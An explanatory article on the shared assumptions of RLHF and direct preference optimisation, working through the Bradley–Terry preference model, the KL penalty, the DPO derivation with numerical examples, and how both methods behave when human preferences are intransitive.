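# The assumptions shared by DPO and RLHF: the Bradley–Terry preference model and KL-regularised reward maximisation

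## What RLHF and DPO do, and the two assumptions they share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways of training a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, well or badly, and developers use these methods to make it favour the continuations that people like. RLHF came first. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which aims at the same result with a much simpler procedure. Both methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for how people choose between responses, and on the KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving away from its starting point.

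### From a preference record to a trained model

RLHF and DPO both start from preference records, each containing a prompt, a response that a labeller preferred, and a response that the same labeller rejected. For example, if the prompt is "Why do cats purr?", the labeller might prefer a response that explains it in a few clear sentences to one that digresses into the history of cat breeding. The record doesn't show how much better the preferred response was, or why. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried marks out of ten, which would seem to carry more information, but two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and their marks drifted as the model's output changed during training.

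RLHF turns a pile of these records into a trained model in three stages. The opening stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the pretrained model to imitate good example responses. They keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference policy. ("Policy" is reinforcement-learning vocabulary; here it means the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.)

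The next stage trains a reward model, typically another copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number, the reward. The reward model scores both responses in each record, and training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

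DPO keeps RLHF's fine-tuning step and replaces everything after it. It uses no separate reward model, and the language model does not have to generate text during training. Rafailov and colleagues instead compute a score from the language model's own probabilities. They divide the probability that the current policy gives a response by the probability that the reference policy gives it, take the logarithm, and multiply by a constant β. The result, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

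DPO then puts this score into the same loss that RLHF uses for its reward model, and adjusts the language model directly to reduce it. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the steps are larger on records where the implicit reward ranks the rejected response higher. One supervised loss on a fixed set of records thus replaces RLHF's two stages. A few lines of algebra explain why this score should lead to the policy RLHF is meant to find, and they rely on both the Bradley–Terry model and the KL penalty.

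### The Bradley–Terry model

A score predicts nothing about people's choices until somebody specifies how scores turn into choices. The Bradley–Terry model does it this way:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(a) is the reward of response a, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When two responses have equal rewards, people choose each half the time. When the rewards differ by 1, people choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3, but it never reaches 100%.

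Developers train a reward model by minimising −log σ(gap) over the records, where the gap is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. The loss on a record is 0.31 if the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1.

The Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so the data determine the scores only up to a constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the reward of another response to the same prompt.

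Under Bradley–Terry, if p is the probability that people prefer one response to another, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) equals the difference between the two responses' rewards. Reward differences add, so the odds multiply. If people prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time, the model implies that they must prefer a to c 88% of the time.

The assumption that odds multiply is quite strong, and it is the whole content of the model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits the statistician I. J. Good (1955) with deriving the model from this assumption alone. The assumption is enough because we can take any response c as the zero point and define every other response's score r as its log-odds against c. If odds multiply, the log-odds of a over b is the log-odds of a over c plus that of c over b, which is r(a) − r(b).

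Fang and colleagues express the same restriction by counting free parameters. A set of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own probability, but Bradley–Terry has only n − 1 free parameters. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and 9 parameters.

The idea dates from 1927, nearly a hundred years before DPO, when the psychologist Thurstone considered how people compare things like specimens of handwriting in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He proposed that each time someone looks at a specimen, the impression of its excellence lands at a slightly different point on a mental scale, and the person picks whichever specimen makes the higher impression on that occasion. In his simplest version, Case V, all impressions fluctuate independently and by the same amount, so the distance between two specimens on the scale can be calculated from how often people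 pick one over the other. Thurstone assumed that the fluctuations follow a bell curve. If they follow a Gumbel distribution instead (a lopsided curve from the statistics of extreme values) and the other assumptions stay the same, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about equally well.

Thurstone meant his law primarily for one observer judging the same pair many times. He thought it reasonable to pool a group's judgements as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". RLHF datasets routinely pool the judgements of many labellers.

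The logistic version came from chess. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He gave each player a positive strength u, so that player r beats player s with probability u_r/(u_r + u_s). Writing each strength as e to the power of a score turns this fraction into the logistic formula. Zermelo tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* dates Zermelo's paper to 1928, though many authors cite it as 1929. Glickman found no citation of it in the literature on paired comparisons before 1955.

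Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry reinvented the model in 1952, and it is now named after them. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, a short historical note, quotes their advice to judge differences by the logarithms of the strengths, which lie on a linear scale. In RLHF, these logarithms are called rewards.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that, in any choice, the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. In a well-known counterexample, a traveller is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus. Adding an identical blue bus should not make the traveller less likely to drive, but the axiom implies that the probability of driving falls from a half to a third. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to choose the best of four responses and fitted Luce's formula to their choices, so they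 assumed the full axiom. With two responses per record, Luce's formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) introduced the Bradley–Terry model into the training of modern neural networks. Labellers watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward function whose total over each clip would predict these choices, and compared the reward to the Elo ratings of chess players.

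They also amended the model to assume a 10% chance that the labeller responds at random, because people make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the answer. This limits the predicted probability of a preference to 95%, however large the gap in reward. Neither the standard reward-model loss that Rafailov and colleagues set out nor the DPO loss includes this allowance.

### The KL penalty

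Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

Take a prompt with just two possible responses, A and B, and a reference policy that gives each of them 50%. If training moves the policy to 80% A and 20% B, the divergence is

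0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193.

If the reference policy gives A and B 50% each, a policy that always gives A has a divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats (using natural logarithms). Moving towards responses that the reference policy almost never produces increases the divergence far more. If the reference gave A 99% and B 1%, an even split would have a divergence of 1.61 nats. If the reference never gave B, any policy that sometimes did would have an infinite divergence.

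The KL-regularised objective, which both methods seek to maximise, is the expected reward minus β times this divergence, averaged over prompts. The KL coefficient β sets the exchange rate between the two. Here is the two-response example again, starting from an even split, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B:

| Policy (A / B) | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
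|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.607 | 0.781 |
| 100% / 0% | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.931 |

At β = 1 the 80/20 policy scores higher than the policy that always gives A, but at β = 0.1 it scores lower. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a β of 0.1 may constrain the policy more in one paper than in another.

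Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's output to a fixed average and spread for a similar reason, then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. But runs with the same β sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference model, so for their writing-style tasks they varied β during training to hold the divergence near 6 or 10 nats.

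The KL penalty is there partly to keep the text fluent. In the style experiments, labellers judged whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. When they trained a model against an automatic sentiment score with no penalty, one continuation included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the KL penalty with a simple bonus for variety produced similar gibberish.

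The other reason for the KL constraint is that the reward model was trained on responses from the reference policy, or something close to it. Its scores for very different text are unreliable, and reinforcement learning will find responses that it scores too highly. The result is over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Rafailov and colleagues justify the constraint in the same way, and add that it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

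An accident in the 2019 project shows how little the KL penalty does beyond keeping the text natural. A bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

RLHF includes the KL penalty as a term in the objective and estimates it on responses newly sampled from the policy. The DPO loss has no such term, and β and the reference policy enter through the implicit reward instead. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes DPO's constraint as implicit, meaning that it holds at the optimal solution but does not restrain the policy before training reaches it.

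In DPO, β determines how much training must change the response probabilities to produce a given implicit reward gap. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1, which gives a predicted preference of 73%, requires training to multiply the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by e^10, or about 22,000. The change per token can still be small, because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens (the word-pieces in which the model writes). Raising each token's probability by 5% across a 200-token response would multiply the response's probability by about 17,000.

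### What it means for each assumption to fail

"Assumption" has two senses here. The Bradley–Terry model is a claim about people, and it can be false. For example, it is false of labellers who prefer a to b 73% of the time, b to c 73% of the time, and a to c only 75% of the time, although such preferences are not strange. The KL penalty is a design choice rather than a claim about people, and it works badly if β is poorly chosen. If β is too small, the policy can drift to where the reward model is unreliable, and if β is too large, the model barely changes.

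One way that claims about people can go wrong is structural misspecification, which means that the true preferences cannot be written as differences of any scores, however large the model. The labellers in the 73–73–75 example are one case. Fang and colleagues give a starker one, a preference cycle like rock–paper–scissors. If a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each 70% of the time, the odds around the loop multiply to about 12.7, whereas Bradley–Terry requires exactly 1. *Mind the Gap* (2026) concludes more generally that no single-number reward can capture cyclic preferences perfectly.

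Training can still go ahead. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) explains that maximum likelihood, the fitting method behind the reward-model loss, finds the closest set of probabilities that some scores can produce. Closeness is again measured by a KL divergence, but between preference probabilities rather than policies. For the 70% cycle, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the three fitted scores are equal, so the model predicts indifference (50%) for every pair even though people have a clear preference in each.

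Capacity misspecification is a more ordinary problem, in which suitable scores exist but the chosen model class does not contain them. For example, three responses might have true scores of 0, 1 and 3, while the model can only produce evenly spaced scores. If most of the records compare the lower two responses, the fitted spacing comes out near 1. If most compare the upper two, it comes out near 2. The fitted scores therefore depend on which pairs the labellers are shown most often, even though their preferences are the same in both cases.

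*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) explains that DPO can only fit rewards that some policy in its class can express, because the language model also serves as the reward model. DPO picks the closest of these rewards, weighting each pair of responses by how often it occurs in the data. A larger or more flexible model may remove that problem, but it would not help with cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

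## The derivation that makes the two methods equivalent

RLHF trains a reward model and then searches for the policy that does best under it. DPO can skip the search because, when the penalty is a KL divergence, a short formula gives the best policy for any reward. Reinforcement learning researchers already knew this formula. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward for which a given policy is best, then put that reward into the Bradley–Terry model.

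To work through the derivation with a small example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so it produces the worst response most often. The KL coefficient β is initially 1.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the KL-regularised objective is

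Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all possible responses y. The KL penalty enters at this line. The Bradley–Terry model plays no part yet, and r can be any reward at all.

Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the weights in square brackets don't add up to 1. Call their total Z. Dividing every weight by Z produces a proper probability distribution,

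π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z depends on the reference policy and the rewards but not on π, so training can only change the KL term. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, π* is the unique optimal policy.

In the example, the weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for A, 0.3 × e = 0.815 for B, and 0.2 × e² = 1.478 for C. Their sum is Z = 2.793, and dividing each weight by Z gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. C goes from the least likely response to the most likely, but A still has a probability of 18%.

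The formula also shows that the best policy, π*, scores log Z = 1.027 on the objective, and that every other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*. The reference policy scores 0.7. Always giving C scores only 0.391, because the penalty of log 5 offsets most of the reward of 2.

Deriving π* also requires assuming that the policy can be any distribution over responses, but a neural network may be unable to represent π* exactly.

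Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 possible responses of exactly 200 tokens. This is why RLHF uses reinforcement learning to move towards π* instead of calculating it directly.

### Reading the reward off the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

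r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. This step requires β to be positive and the reference policy to give every response a nonzero probability. Language models ordinarily meet the second condition because they give every possible next token a nonzero probability.

The table applies the formula to the example, and then repeats the exercise with β = 0.5.

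| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Implicit reward, β = 1 | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| Implicit reward, β = 0.5 | −1.31 | −0.31 | 0.69 |

Halving β concentrates the best policy much more on C, which now has a probability of 80%. In both cases, the implicit rewards are lower than the original 0, 1 and 2 by β log Z, which is 1.03 when β = 1 and 1.31 when β = 0.5. But the gaps between neighbouring responses are still exactly 1, as they should be.

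Recovering the reward gaps requires the β used in training. Computing them with β = 1 from the policy trained with β = 0.5 would give gaps of 2, twice the correct value.

### Why a constant per prompt does not matter

The missing β log Z does not matter, because adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the best policy nor the Bradley–Terry predictions. Adding 5 to the rewards in the example (with β = 1) multiplies every weight by e⁵, or about 148. It multiplies Z by the same factor, which cancels when each weight is divided by Z.

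Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that exactly one reward function in each family of equivalent rewards can be written as β log(π/π_ref), the one for which Z equals 1. In the example with β = 1, this reward function is (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97). A policy can therefore represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences that a reward model can, as long as the policy can be any distribution.

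In practice the constant does affect reinforcement learning, because the updates become noisy if the rewards for a prompt are all very high or very low. Earlier RLHF projects dealt with this by subtracting the reward of a human-written response, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as a crude one-sample estimate of β log Z. DPO does not need this correction.

### From preferences to the DPO loss

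Human judgement comes in with the Bradley–Terry model, at the line

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

Now replace each reward by its expression in terms of the best policy. Both rewards contain the same β log Z, because both responses answer the same prompt, and the subtraction removes it:

P(a beats b) = σ( β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π*(b)/π_ref(b)) ).

The partition function, which could not be calculated in practice, cancels out. In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A. The gap is 2, so the predicted preference for C over A is 88%, the same as with the original rewards.

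Z cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in rewards. If preferences depended on the ratio of two rewards, for example, Z would remain. Z also cancels in Luce's formula for choices among several responses, from which Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO for full rankings.

DPO then puts the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown π*, and fits it to the labels by maximum likelihood. For a record with preferred response w and rejected response l, the loss is

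−log σ( β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ).

This last line assumes that the records are a fair sample of people's choices. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, on every record. Suppose many labellers compare A and B, and 73% of them choose B. The average loss for this pair is lowest, at 0.582, when the implicit reward of B exceeds that of A by 1. It can't reach zero, because 27% of the labellers choose A. A policy that has the right reward gap for every pair is the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, (0.18, 0.29, 0.53).

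*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivation and sorts the many later variants of DPO by the part of the loss they change. Variants that replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance also need a new formula for the implicit reward, because the logarithm in the current formula comes from the KL penalty.

The derivation shows that the two methods have the same optimum, but not that training reaches it. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by having a model continue film reviews, with an automatic sentiment classifier as the true reward. They varied the strength of the constraint and measured both the reward and the KL divergence during training. At any given divergence, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO could use the true reward directly. PPO must therefore have failed to reach the optimum, since no method can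 beat a policy that is already optimal. Rafailov and colleagues ran this comparison of their own method on a small model, and a better-tuned PPO might have come closer.

### One objective for both methods

The derivation goes through a reward, although labellers only ever supply preferences. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, removed the reward and wrote an objective directly in terms of preference probabilities. They call it ΨPO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi), and it asks for the policy that maximises

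E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is a response from the policy in training, and y′ is a response from μ, the policy that supplied the responses for labellers to compare. Ψ sets how much a given improvement in preference probability is worth, and it can be any function that never decreases as the probability rises. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the objective is the policy's average win rate against μ, minus the penalty. IPO, the alternative to DPO that the same researchers propose, is based on this objective.

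RLHF and DPO correspond instead to choosing the log-odds as Ψ. With log-odds, raising a preference from 50% to 73% counts about as much as raising it from 95% to 98%. Azar and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, if the Bradley–Terry model is true and Ψ is the log-odds, then ΨPO, RLHF and DPO all have the same optimal policy.

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of y over y′ is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ drawn from μ gives r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't change which policy is best. If μ produces A, B and C equally often in the example, their average log-odds are −1, 0 and 1, which are their rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus 1.

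The shared Bradley–Terry assumption commits both methods to maximising an average of log-odds rather than how often people prefer the model's responses. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a near-certain preference can outweigh the KL penalty at any fixed β.

### What happens when the preference model is false

Proposition 1 doesn't cover the case where people don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. If DPO and RLHF went wrong in different ways in that case, a developer might be able to avoid the damage by choosing the right one. Proposition 4, a less well-known result in the appendix of the same paper, largely rules this out.

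If some reward function r minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, given people's true preference probabilities and the policy μ that supplies the comparisons, then RLHF with r as its reward has the same optimal policy as DPO. This holds whether or not the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model.

The two methods are equivalent because they minimise the same loss. By the algebra above, the Bradley–Terry loss of any reward equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for it, whether or not the predictions are correct. Conversely, every policy that gives every response non-zero probability is optimal for its own implicit reward. Suppose RLHF fits a reward r that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. If some policy had a lower DPO loss than the optimal policy for r, its implicit reward would have a lower Bradley–Terry loss than r, so r would not be the minimiser.

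A small change to the running example shows this. People still prefer B to A and C to B 73% of the time each, but they now prefer C to A only 75% of the time, a pattern that no scores can reproduce. If labellers compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0, 0.72 and 1.44. These predict 67%, 67% and 81%, none of which matches the actual rates. With β = 1, RLHF's best policy for these rewards is (0.26, 0.31, 0.43). DPO minimises the same loss, so it produces the same reward gaps of 0.72 and the same policy.

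ΨPO averages the true log-odds instead of fitting scores, which gives gaps of 0.70. The difference from RLHF and DPO is small in this example, but it means that describing them as maximising average log-odds is exact only when Bradley–Terry is true.

One condition of Proposition 4 is that a minimiser exists, meaning that the best-fitting rewards are finite. If everyone always prefers C to A or B, raising C's reward always improves the fit a little more, so no finite value is best. The condition can easily fail in a dataset where each pair has only one label. Three records that put A above B, B above C, and A above C are enough to violate it, even if the labellers were close to indifferent.

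The result also compares the best of all possible reward functions with the best of all possible policies. The two may not match if the model classes are limited, and with finite data one training procedure may come closer to its optimum than the other.

The two methods can share more than one optimal policy. If labellers never compare response C with any other, the data don't constrain its reward and the DPO loss doesn't constrain its probability. Azar and colleagues describe a similar case for IPO, in which the data cover only two of three responses, and find infinitely many policies that minimise the loss. Each RLHF solution still has a matching DPO solution, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that an RLHF run and a DPO run will reach matching ones.

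Within these limits, if human preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, both methods lead to the same wrong policy. That misfit alone is therefore no reason to prefer one method to the other.

### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference policy is good enough. Their argument begins with a consequence of the formula for π*. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l,

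log(π*(w)/π*(l)) = log(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) + (r(w) − r(l))/β.

For any two responses, the optimal policy's difference in log-probability equals the reference policy's difference plus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference policy favours the lower-reward response strongly enough, the reward term is too small to reverse the order.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives the rejected response 100 times as often as the preferred one, the reward gap is 2, and β is 1. The log-ratio of preferred to rejected rises from −4.6 to −2.6, so the optimal policy still gives the rejected response about 13.5 times as often, even though people prefer the other response 88% of the time. The optimal policy would give the preferred response more often only if β were below about 0.43.

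Yang and colleagues are right about this point, which is easy to overlook. They also claim that in such cases RLHF and DPO optimise "fundamentally different objectives". They argue that RLHF stops at the optimum that keeps the reference model's ordering, while DPO keeps pushing the preferred response upwards without limit. According to their theorem, the objectives are equivalent if and only if the reward gap outweighs the reference model's bias for every pair in the data.

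The "only if" half of the proof doesn't support that. It shows that the DPO loss falls when some probability is shifted from the rejected response to the preferred one, starting from RLHF's best policy. But the calculation counts only records in which the labeller chose the preferred response. Under Bradley–Terry with a gap of 2, 12% of labellers choose the other one, and their records belong in the dataset too. With both kinds included, the average DPO loss is 0.365 at RLHF's optimum and would rise to 0.559 if the policy moved up to even odds. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, at odds of 1 to 13.5.

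The calculation also does not depend on the assumption that the reference policy ranks the pair wrongly. It would work for an excellent reference policy too, which would contradict the other half of the theorem, under which the methods agree in that case.

If the dataset instead contains only one label for the pair, Yang and colleagues are right that the DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely. But the reward model's loss also keeps falling as the reward gap grows. Neither method has a finite optimum in this case, whatever the reference policy, and Proposition 4 excludes it.

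In their appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the reference policy's ordering, and that RLHF would also favour the rejected response. They consider RLHF more transparent because its trade-off between reward and the KL penalty is explicit, whereas DPO's loss curve wouldn't reveal the problem to a developer. That may well be a practical advantage of RLHF, but it doesn't make the objectives different.

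Neither RLHF nor DPO guarantees that the trained model will give a preferred response more probability than a rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses one formula to simulate perfect training under either method, and measures how many pairs the resulting policy would rank correctly. Even with perfect training, the policy would rank some pairs incorrectly, because reference models rarely start with the correct rankings. Actual trained models do much worse than the simulated ones, so the reference policy explains only part of their errors.

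How often the best policy keeps the reference model's ordering in practice is less certain. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues estimate that the best policy would favour the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47, while the average correction from the reward was only 0.20. That correction implies an average reward gap of 0.02, or a preference of only 50.5%. The reward scores were probably not on the log-odds scale that the formula requires, so the true correction could be much larger.

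Response length may account for much of the spread in the log-ratios. Every extra token makes a response less probable, so a model will usually assign a higher probability to a short rejected answer than to a long preferred one. That difference is weak evidence of which kind of answer the model tends to write.

### What weak gradients add

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck at a policy that improves on the reference but still favours the rejected response. The size of DPO's step on a record is proportional to σ(−g), where g is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, so the steps shrink as g grows. In the 1-to-100 example, σ(−g) is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 when the policy reaches RLHF's optimum, and 0.01 by the time the two responses are equally likely.

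If the data contain labels in their true proportions, then at RLHF's optimum 88% of the records push the preferred response up with a factor of 0.12, and 12% push it down with a factor of 0.88. These effects cancel, so DPO stops changing the policy there.

If all the labels agree, the steps never reach zero, but they get smaller, so a finite training run may well end before the preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one. The weighting factor depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference. A bad reference therefore doesn't weaken the gradient at the start, but it leaves the policy further to go as the steps get smaller. Rafailov and colleagues present this weighting as a strength of DPO, because a simpler loss without it could make the model's text degenerate.

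RLHF also has trouble with such pairs, but for a different reason. It learns from responses the policy generates, and at odds of 1 to 100 the policy hardly ever generates the preferred one.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of a bad reference by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then running preference training on the rest. They compared DPO with their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which requires a larger gap in implicit reward when the reference gives either response a low probability. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the responses.

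| Data used to spoil the reference | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO clearly performs better with a spoiled reference. But the experiment includes no RLHF run from the same starting points, so it can't show that RLHF would have avoided the problem. The design of CPO suggests that RLHF would not have. Yang and colleagues derive CPO by adding a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for ranking preferred responses above rejected ones. That term would be unnecessary if the original objective already ensured that ranking.

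## Mathematical results on preferences that no single score can reproduce

If people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO still have the same optimal policy, but that policy is wrong. The size of the error depends on how closely score differences can fit the preferences and on which pairs of responses the labellers compare.

### The triangle condition

Take three responses to the same prompt, a, b and c. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for each pair is the difference between two rewards. Going round the triangle from a to b to c and back to a, each reward enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the three log-odds must sum to zero:

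log-odds(a over b) + log-odds(b over c) + log-odds(c over a) = 0.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, also prove the converse. If the sum is zero for every triangle, some set of scores reproduces every preference exactly. Their proof is much like Good's derivation of the model.

If the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle, they also sum to zero around every longer loop. For example, a loop through a, b, c and d splits into two triangles that share the side between a and c. That side cancels because the log-odds of a over c is minus the log-odds of c over a. Ten responses form 120 triangles, but only 36 of the triangle conditions are independent, which is the difference between the 45 probabilities and the 9 free parameters counted by Fang and colleagues.

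Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example of a preference cycle in which people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each two-thirds of the time. Each log-odds is log 2, so the sum around the cycle is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Under Bradley–Terry, a single score would require the sum to be zero.

Preferences can also violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose people prefer a to b 70% of the time, b to c 70% of the time, and a to c 75% of the time. The majority ranks the responses a, b, c, and a's lead over c is larger than its lead over b. But Bradley–Terry requires the log-odds of preferring a to c to equal the sum of the log-odds for the other two pairs, which is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70. People would then prefer a to c 84% of the time. The observed 75% gives log-odds of only 1.10, which is 0.60 too low.

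No rule that gives the higher-scoring response the better chance of being preferred can reproduce the cycle, because scores can't keep falling all the way round a loop. The ordered example rules out the logistic curve but not every curve. A curve that reached 70% at a score gap of 1 and 75% at a gap of 2 would fit it, but Thurstone's bell curve would not, because it predicts 85% for a over c. Pooling the judgements of people who disagree can produce either pattern.

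### What fitting recovers

Fitting such preferences gives the closest probabilities that any scores can produce. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show how each pair counts towards that closeness. The Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

the average, over compared pairs, of KL(true preference ‖ predicted preference).

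The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, regardless of which response wins, so the fit depends mostly on the pairs that labellers see most often.

In the ordered example, if labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting gap between neighbouring scores is 0.66. The model predicts a preference rate of 66% for each neighbouring pair and 79% for a over c, when the true rates are 70% and 75%. The ranking is still correct, but the optimal policy also depends on the sizes of the gaps. The fitted gap between a and c is 0.23 larger than their true log-odds, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy favours a over c about ten times more strongly than it would if the gap matched those log-odds.

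For the two-thirds cycle, as for the 70% cycle, equal sampling gives three equal scores. The reward in RLHF is then constant, so only the KL penalty matters and the best policy is the reference policy. DPO starts at the reference policy with a loss of 0.693, and no other policy has a lower loss. A predictor that knew the labellers' true preferences would have a loss of 0.637, but a developer who saw that the DPO loss never fell might conclude that the labellers were choosing at random.

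This outcome is fairly harmless, but it depends on equal sampling. If labellers compare a with b and b with c, but never c with a, score gaps of log 2 between a and b and between b and c fit the data perfectly. These gaps imply that people prefer a to c 80% of the time, when people actually prefer c 67% of the time. The training loss does not reveal the error, because it is already the lowest any predictor could achieve on the sampled pairs.

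The table shows what happens as labellers compare the missing pair more often. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and people's true preference for a over c is 33% in every row.

| Comparisons of c with a, relative to each other pair | Predicted preference for a over c | Probability of a in the best policy (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99.9% |
| One tenth as many | 74% | 99.4% |
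| Half as many | 58% | 82% |
| Equally many | 50% | 33% |

Each response in the cycle beats one rival and loses to the other, so a is no better than the other two. The policy concentrates on a only because of which comparisons the developer collected. Adding a few comparisons of the missing pair barely reduces this concentration. Since RLHF and DPO minimise the same loss, the table applies to both.

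Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on synthetic data with 16 possible responses and known scores between −1 and 1. They constructed one set of preferences that followed a Bradley–Terry model. They also constructed a second set that did not follow Bradley–Terry, but whose closest Bradley–Terry model was the one behind the first set. They then trained small neural networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons from each set.

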